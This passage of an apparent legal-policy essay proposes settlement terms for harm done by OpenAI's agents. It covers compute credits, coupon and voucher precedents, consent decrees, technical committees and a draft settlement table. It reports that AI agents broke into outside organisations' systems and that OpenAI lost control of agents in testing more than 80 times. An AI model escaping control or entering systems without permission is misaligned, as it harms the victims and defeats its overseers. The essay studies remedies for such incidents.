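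Red Hat, which sells software based on the free Linux operating system, offered to give the schools free software so that Microsoft could spend the settlement on computers. Red Hat estimated that this would increase the number of computers from 200,000 to more than a million, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reaches Settlement in 100 Class Action Lawsuits* (2001).

Apple and other competitors argued that the free products would hurt their sales. Many educators liked the goal but wanted more say over what schools received, and 56 education technology experts and advocates signed a letter of objection. Microsoft and the plaintiffs' lawyers changed the plan to meet some of these concerns, but it still failed.

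Judge Motz could not tell whether the offer was adequate because he lacked enough evidence of what the customers' claims were worth (*In re Microsoft Corp. Antitrust Litigation*, 2002). He also thought the foundation had too little money. Microsoft valued the deal at roughly $1.1 billion, but Motz agreed with critics that it could be worth much less, according to CNNMoney's *MSFT private settlement denied* (2002).

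Motz's best-known objection was that the settlement might harm competition by flooding schools, one of the few markets where Microsoft was not the strongest company, with free software. More than 40% of American schools used Apple's computers. Pinsent Masons' *Microsoft schools settlement rejected* quotes his concern that the free software might amount to "court-approved predatory pricing". He would have preferred more cash, which could pay for new computers or other companies' software. ChargePoint later made a similar complaint about Volkswagen's Electrify America.

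Hugging Face's community resembles those schools in one way. It is built around open models, which compete with the closed models OpenAI mostly sells, so $100 million of OpenAI credits could draw some members towards OpenAI. Meeting Delangue's request for both open and closed models would reduce that risk.

The objection is weaker against OpenAI than it was against Microsoft. The plaintiffs had accused Microsoft of abusing its dominance, so a settlement that extended it would have repeated the alleged wrong. OpenAI's agents broke into computers, and free credits would not repeat that. Motz's difficulty with the value of the claims applies equally here, because Hugging Face appears to have published no estimate of its losses.

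### California's vouchers

A year later, Microsoft settled the California cases on much better terms. Customers received vouchers instead of free Microsoft software, and could use them towards computers and software from any manufacturer. After buying a product, a customer sent the receipt and voucher to the administrator, who repaid the voucher's value in money.

Marchiano (2006) sets out the voucher terms in *In re Microsoft I-V Cases*. Vouchers were worth $16 for each copy of Windows or another Microsoft operating system, $5 for Word, $26 for Excel and $29 for the Office bundle. Ordinary customers could claim up to $100 with a sworn statement and no receipt for the original software. They had four years to use the vouchers and could transfer up to $650 worth to someone else.

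The settlement had a face value of $1.1 billion. Two thirds of whatever customers didn't claim or use went to schools with many low-income pupils, and Microsoft kept the rest. The schools also received vouchers, and could spend half the value on hardware, software or training and the other half on software from Microsoft or its competitors. One customer argued that California law required the leftovers to go to other organisations, such as legal aid groups, but Marchiano's court disagreed and upheld the deal.

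By December 28, 2004, customers had filed only about 620,000 claims, equal to about 4% of the estimated 14 million eligible people and businesses, according to Bekker (2005), in *Time Running Out on California ClassAction Settlement Case*. However, the claimants included 80 of California's 100 largest businesses, and one business could claim for thousands of licences.

By 2016 the schools' share had passed $450 million, according to CapRadio's *Settlement Against Microsoft Could Bring Millions of Dollars in Supplies* (2016). If that was two thirds of the leftovers, customers had left at least $675 million of the $1.1 billion unused, and Microsoft had kept at least $225 million. Education Week (2006) reported that customers in Minnesota claimed $64 million of a possible $174.5 million, and that $55.2 million went back to Microsoft.

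Customers could spend their vouchers on any manufacturer's products, but the economist Aaron Edlin predicted in InternetNews' *California settles score with Microsoft coupons* that many would choose Microsoft's anyway because it dominated the market. Microsoft would then recover some of the money as sales. Giving customers a choice is still better than forcing them to buy from Microsoft, since competitors have a chance to win the sale.

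### Why don't people use coupons?

California's vouchers did fairly well compared with other coupon settlements. In 1994 a federal judge in Minnesota refused to approve coupons for customers of the lender ITT after learning that customers in a similar settlement had redeemed two of 96,754 coupons. In 2007 Ford settled a lawsuit over its Explorer vehicles by offering about a million owners up to $500 off a new Ford. Two years later the owners had reportedly redeemed 75 coupons, and the lawyers were due about $25 million.

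A coupon usually requires people to spend more of their own money with the company that wronged them, which many don't want to do. Compute credits are better in one respect, because recipients can use them without paying anything. But using them still takes time and skill, and they often expire.

Congress restricted coupon settlements in the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005. If the lawyers' fee is a share of the coupons' value, the judge must base it only on the coupons that people redeem. The judge may hear expert evidence on what the coupons are really worth, and must explain in writing why the settlement is fair. The judge can also send part of the value of unclaimed coupons to charities or governments.

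A case about Hewlett-Packard's printers shows the Act's effect most clearly. The company offered customers up to $5 million in "e-credits", which worked only on its website, expired after six months and were not transferable. In 2013 a federal appeals court overturned the lawyers' fees because the trial judge had set them without working out how much customers had redeemed. A court would see credits that expire and work only on one developer's models in much the same way.

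The Act applies to federal class actions, so it would not govern a private deal between OpenAI and Hugging Face or a settlement with California's attorney general. Its redemption rule is still worth copying, because if credits count only when somebody uses them, the developer has a reason to make them easy to use.

What happens to unused computing power matters just as much. *No Claim, No Gain*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues against returning unclaimed money to the defendant and favours automatic payments where the defendant already knows who its customers are. OpenAI could credit some victims automatically, because it knows many of the accounts its agents used.

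### Which fixes would work?

A provider-neutral credit would work like a California voucher. A defender would rent processors or buy model access from any company, and the developer would pay the bill. This would prevent the developer from tying defenders to its own products, but the developer would be paying other companies' prices, so *c* would rise to about 1, removing the saving that made payment in kind attractive. The credit would then amount to cash that people can spend only on computing. That may be a good remedy, but it doesn't depend on the defendant being an AI company. Much of the money would also go to Nvidia, which makes most of the chips and is buying Hugging Face.

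Another fix is to let recipients take cash instead, as Teva's settlement did, but at a better rate. In the earlier example, the remedy should cost the developer $40 million, and each dollar of credits costs it 30 cents. Each recipient could choose between its share of $40 million in cash and its share of $133 million in credits. Those who valued the credits at more than 30 cents on the dollar would take them, and the rest would take the cash.

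The cash option protects recipients even if the developer lies about its costs. Suppose the developer claims that each dollar of credits costs it 60 cents, and so offers only $67 million of them. Recipients who value the credits at a little over 60 cents on the dollar would still take them and get slightly more than $40 million of value. But the developer would spend only $20 million, half of what it should. So a cash option can't replace an audit if the remedy is also meant to deter.

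The two fixes work best together. A settlement could offer credits for the developer's own restricted models, which nobody else can supply, and provide the rest as cash or credits that work with any provider. There is little reason for OpenAI to supply ordinary processor time when defenders can rent the same chips from Nebius.

### Who should hand out the credits?

American scientists have shared scarce computers for years. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power from public and private sources. Nvidia pledged $30 million of computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million of cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million of credits for research on AI safety and AI's effects on society.

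Researchers apply with a short proposal, and the government programme runs the selection. Donors still have some influence because they decide what to give and can restrict its use, as OpenAI did. A court ordering computing power as a remedy could remove that influence by setting the purposes itself.

ACCESS, another NSF programme, comes closest to a provider-neutral credit. Researchers exchange its credits for time on whichever participating system suits their work. Small allocations need only a brief description. Larger requests go to reviewers, and the largest need a detailed proposal, which a panel considers twice a year.

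A defence fund could use the same tiers but award credits faster. The maintainers of a library under attack might get a few thousand dollars of credits within hours, while a group that wanted $5 million to build a detection tool would wait for a full review. The fund would also need broader eligibility, because the NSF programmes mainly serve researchers at American institutions, while shared software often depends on volunteers in several countries without institutional backing.

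An independent body would also have to guard against misuse. Criminals have been reselling access to AI models obtained through promotional offers, according to an ITPro headline. Misuse of processor time is a nuisance, but misuse of a model that specialises in finding security flaws could be dangerous. The developer could therefore reasonably refuse to give such a model to a particular applicant. It should have to explain the refusal to the independent body, and the value of the grant should go to another defender instead of back to the developer.

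## How could an in-kind settlement be written and enforced?

OpenAI and Hugging Face could settle within days by signing a contract. A consent decree would take longer and would need a lawsuit and a judge's approval. The extra trouble is worthwhile mainly for in-kind remedies, because two companies can argue for years about whether a set of records is complete, while it is easy to tell whether a cash payment has arrived.

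### Contract or consent decree?

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and they can keep its terms secret. If OpenAI failed to hand over some traces, Hugging Face would normally have to file a new lawsuit, and the court might award damages instead of the traces. Hugging Face also couldn't rely on a large fine for each day of delay, because American courts generally won't enforce a contract penalty that is far out of proportion to the likely loss. Environmental consent decrees, by contrast, routinely set daily fines.

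Secrecy may suit both companies, but it hurts other victims. If Hugging Face had quietly obtained its traces in August, RubyGems would not have known that OpenAI was willing to release any.

A consent decree begins with a lawsuit, which the plaintiff can file on the day the parties settle. The parties negotiate the wording, and the judge usually approves or rejects it without rewriting it. In federal antitrust cases, the public can comment first, and the judge must decide whether the deal is in the public interest. That was the only issue left for Judge Kollar-Kotelly in *Memorandum Opinion*, the ruling on the government's settlement with Microsoft. Once the judge signs the agreement, it becomes a court order, normally a public one, which the judge can enforce without a new lawsuit.

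The parties can also agree to more than a judge would have imposed after a trial. A court might refuse to order OpenAI to pay for a general defence fund, but approve one that OpenAI had accepted to settle California's suit.

### Enforcing and changing a decree

A company that disobeys a decree can be held in contempt of court. The judge can fine it until it complies and make it compensate the other side. But the order has to be clear. In the LabMD case, a court threw out the FTC's order because it was too vague, and the Supreme Court may soon require even more clarity.

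A judge ordered Apple to let app makers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple did so but charged a commission of up to 27% on those purchases, and the judge found it in contempt. On June 30, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the text doesn't mention what the company did. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge to Contempt Order* explains that Apple argues some appeals courts look only at the text, while Epic denies that the courts disagree. If Apple wins, an AI developer could defeat the purpose of a loosely worded settlement without being in contempt, as long as it followed the text.

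A decree may also need to change when events don't go as expected. In 1979, officials in Boston agreed to build a jail with a separate cell for everyone awaiting trial. They expected the number of male prisoners to fall from 245 to 226, but it rose. Ten years later, the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court held that a party seeking such a change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly and that its proposal fits the change. Showing that the terms are "no longer convenient" is not enough. A party that expected the change when it signed the decree faces a "heavy burden".

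*Rufo* concerned a public institution, and *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell* (Goldfarb, 1997) found that lower courts disagreed about how far to apply it beyond such institutions. California's courts have a broadly similar rule for changing injunctions. Under either rule, a frontier developer would struggle to argue that it hadn't expected new models.

### Microsoft's technical committee

Judges cannot check software themselves. After courts found that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, the settlement that took effect in 2002 set up a committee of three technical experts to help check Microsoft's compliance. Among other things, Microsoft had to document how Windows computers communicate with servers so that other companies' servers could work with them.

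The committee could read Microsoft's source code, interview its staff and install monitoring software at its data centres, and it tested Windows Vista before release. By 2006 the committee and its staff had grown to 40 people, according to *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The committee also set deadlines for meeting general duties. Microsoft had to deal with high-priority faults in the documentation within seven days and medium-priority ones within 17. These deadlines helped to close hundreds of faults.

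Microsoft expected to document the technology in nine months, but the work took years because it had never kept proper documentation and some of the engineers who understood the technology had left. In 2006 the court made a senior executive, Robert Muglia, directly responsible for rewriting the documentation (*United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation*, 2006, on Justia). In *New York v. Microsoft Corp*, Kollar-Kotelly (2008) extended other parts of the decree because of the delay. eWeek reported that the extension ran to November 2009, although seven states had wanted five years. Microsoft then agreed to at least 18 months more, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requests Extension of Microsoft Final Judgment*. In total, supervision lasted more than eight years instead of the planned five.

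Arnao and colleagues call the committee a success and want Google's to have similar powers. Their group includes people from DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, which would benefit from strict supervision of Google. But their account of the committee's work is detailed, and it is hard to see how the judge could have assessed the documentation without technical help. An expert committee still can't get good records from a company that doesn't have them. OpenAI's transcripts, which lacked the times of the agents' actions, would pose the same problem.

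### The Google search judgment

In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. After a second trial, he chose the remedies and told the parties to draft a judgment together, but they didn't agree. "That is when the devil reared its head," he wrote in the opinion issued with the judgment on December 5, 2025.

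The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) is therefore a court's order rather than a consent decree. It requires Google to share parts of its search index and some data about users' searches with "qualified competitors", which pay only the marginal cost. To qualify, a competitor must:

- meet data security standards and accept regular audits
- show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising
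- pose no risk to US national security
- apply again every year.

A licence will forbid recipients from passing on the data without permission or using it for other purposes. Providers of AI chatbots can apply, so OpenAI could receive the data.

Under the judgment against Google, the company pays for a technical committee of five. Google, the federal government and the states as a group each choose one member, and a majority of those three choose the other two. The committee can inspect Google's source code, but its members may not speak publicly about their work. Competitors can complain to the committee, but the judgment gives them no right to enforce it. The judgment lasts six years, and a violation can extend it by at least four more.

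Mehta refused to add general bans on retaliation and on circumventing the order because he found both too vague (opinion reprinted in Picker 2025, *Antitrust*). Instead, the committee must report any attempt at circumvention to the plaintiffs.

By early December 2026, a year after the judgment, there appears to be no public report that Google has shared any user data under it. In January, Google asked to postpone the sharing during its appeal, arguing that it could never recover trade secrets once it had exposed them (The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026)). Mehta refused in May, but only because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet assess the harm (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026)), and Google can ask again.

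Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). Google wants the appeals court to reverse the monopoly finding (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). They jointly requested a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google has also complained to Mehta that the enforcers' proposed measures go beyond the order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

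Two disputes in the Google case would probably recur in an AI case. In one, Google wanted to see everything the committee had considered, including what competitors had told it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) limited Google mainly to what the committee had relied on, because Mehta feared that competitors would otherwise withhold information. Victims of an intrusion might do the same if the developer could read everything they said about their own weak security.

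The other dispute, in Europe, was about redaction. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google tried and failed to remove more than 90% of unique queries from the search data that EU law requires it to share. If a developer could redact its own traces, it might leave very little to study.

### A draft settlement

The draft that follows is the author's own. OpenAI, Hugging Face and California have not proposed or endorsed it, and its sums are illustrative.

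In the earlier example, an incident does $20 million of harm and the whole remedy should cost the developer $40 million. Under the settlement, victims get $20 million in cash, and the developer also pays $10 million into a defence fund and supplies compute credits that cost it $10 million. If the documented losses are higher or lower, the other two sums change in proportion. In addition to the $40 million remedy, the developer releases records.

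The victim and the developer first sign a contract covering the cash and the victim's own records, because those can't wait for a judge's approval. The state's consent decree adopts that contract and adds everything else. The deadlines for paying cash run from the day a victim submits a claim, the deadline for the victim's records from the day the contract is signed, and all other deadlines from the day the judge approves the decree.

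| Term | Measure of performance | Who checks | Penalty for failure | End date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash for direct losses, about $20 million | Undisputed losses paid within 30 days of a claim, the rest within 90 | An accountant both sides accept | 10% annual interest and the victim's legal costs | 2 years, to allow for losses found late |
| Records for each victim | Everything the agents did to that victim, within 7 days | Technical committee | $100,000 a day | When the committee certifies them as complete |
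| Access for investigators | Traces, staff and models, within 30 days | Technical committee | $100,000 a day | 1 year |
| Release to the public | Full report within 90 days, redacted traces within 180 | Technical committee, which decides the redactions | $100,000 a day | 5 years, during which the traces stay online |
| Defence fund, $10 million in cash | Developer pays within 30 days; maintainers accept and release the repairs | Independent board, with a published annual audit | 10% interest if the developer pays late; grantees repay money for work they don't do | 2 years; leftover money goes to other repairs |
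| Compute costing the developer $10 million, or the same sum in cash | Credits that recipients have used | The same accountant | Developer pays cash for any shortfall | 2 years |

The daily fines go to the defence fund. If the developer were six months late with one set of records, it would owe about $18 million in fines, nearly as much as the victims receive in cash.

The state names one member of the technical committee, the victims name another, and those two choose a third. The developer can object only to a conflict of interest. Unlike Google's committee, this one publishes its findings. With ten staff at $300,000 each and the three members paid the same, it would cost $3.9 million a year, which the developer also pays. That is a lot for a $40 million settlement, so there is a strong reason for all the victims of an incident to share one committee.

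To test whether the developer's records are complete, the committee picks 400 events at random from the victim's logs and looks for them in those records. It should find at least 87%. The outside researchers at OpenAI estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' message board, which is a rough guide to what is achievable. If the records were 90% complete, a sample of 400 would usually show between 87% and 93%. The developer must also explain each missing event, and a named executive must certify that nobody has withheld anything.

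The fund's board has five members. The state, the victims and a group of open-source maintainers each choose one, and those three choose the other two. Nobody from the developer or a likely recipient can serve. The board pays only for repairing or detecting the kinds of weakness that the agents exploited.

Each recipient of compute chooses between credits and cash. If a dollar of credits costs the developer 30 cents, $10 million covers about $33 million of credits at list price, and a recipient who chooses cash gets 30 cents for each dollar of credits. The accountant checks the developer's cost figure. The Google judgment defines marginal cost as the change in direct production cost from supplying one more unit. That definition is a useful starting point, but it leaves out the sales a developer loses when its machines are full, so the accountant should add them to the cost.

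### Would the draft survive two years?

The developer's technology will change within that time. The draft therefore promises the strongest model the developer offers approved defenders at the time, rather than a named model. Other technical details go in a separate schedule, which the committee can update every 90 days. The developer has ten days to challenge an update before the judge, and no update can raise the total cost. The separate schedule is meant to avoid the problem in *Rufo*, where the jail's whole architectural plan had become part of the decree, so even a small change to the building technically meant changing a court order.

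The schedule also helps with contempt, because the developer always has a current, written list of what it must do. It doesn't help when the public traces are late, though. Traces published a year late describe models that few people still use, and the fines only partly make up for that.

A competitor might buy the recipient. Nvidia, which makes AI models as well as chips, is already buying Hugging Face. The cash should be unaffected, since a sale does not undo a past loss. The defence fund is also safe because the victim never controls it. Records and credits need more care. Google's competitors reapply once a year, but a buyer could learn a great deal in that time. Under the draft, a recipient must give 30 days' notice before a sale closes and qualify again under its new owner. If it fails to qualify, its unused credits go to another defender.

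A settlement cannot make engineers forget what they have read, so the victim receives only the records about its own systems. It may use them for security and legal claims but not for training models. If the developer gets a new owner, the decree binds that owner's business, just as the Google judgment binds Google's successors.

The hardest part to draft is what happens after a second incident. OpenAI has counted more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents in testing, and if each one restarted the whole settlement, the committee would have more paperwork than it could handle. The draft therefore covers a further incident only if an agent enters an outside organisation's systems without permission. In that case, the deadlines for records start again from the day the developer discovers the intrusion, and the committee stays in place for another year.

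The draft treats hiding a new incident as contempt, but not having one, because a developer punished for every escape would have a reason not to look for them. A developer that tells the victim within 72 hours of discovery pays the victim's losses. If outsiders have to trace the attack, the developer pays twice the losses, and the second half goes to the fund. Under this rule, the developer would have paid double for the RubyGems attack. A developer might still hide an incident and hope nobody finds out, so the committee also needs the power to search the logs unannounced.

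### What should the victim give up?

In return, the developer will want a release, which is a promise not to sue. Hugging Face could reasonably release its own claims for the losses it has listed from the July attack, but it should not release claims over later incidents or undiscovered losses. Under section 1542 of California's Civil Code, a general release doesn't cover important claims that the signer didn't know about or suspect. Companies routinely ask the other side to waive that protection, and a victim that hasn't seen the traces should refuse.

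The release takes effect only after the developer has paid and the committee has certified the victim's records. Until then, the developer agrees to pause the deadline for suing. If the developer turns out to have hidden evidence, the release is void. Hugging Face also stays free to help prosecutors and to talk about what happened.

A developer would offer more for a settlement that ended everyone's claims, but Hugging Face has no right to settle other people's claims. In *Martin v. Wilks* (1989), the Supreme Court let white firefighters in Birmingham, Alabama, challenge decisions made under consent decrees to which they had not been parties. Congress later narrowed that ruling for employment cases, but the general principle that a settlement does not bind outsiders still stands. The main exception is a class action, where a settlement can bind people who do not opt out. A class action would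 be a poor fit here because some of the victims may not know that the agents affected them.

It is fairer to limit claims against the settling company by others who share the blame. If a California judge finds that a settlement was made in good faith, other wrongdoers generally can't make the settling company contribute to what they owe. After such a finding, the Modal customer who left a sandbox open could not seek contribution from OpenAI, but the victims could still sue that customer.

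Other victims can use the cash pool without going to court. An account holder that takes $50,000 from the pool gives up its claim for the losses the payment covers, so the developer does not pay twice for the same harm. One that takes nothing keeps its whole claim. If valid claims exceed $20 million, the developer tops up the pool, so Hugging Face's early settlement doesn't leave less for a victim that finds out a year later that it was harmed.
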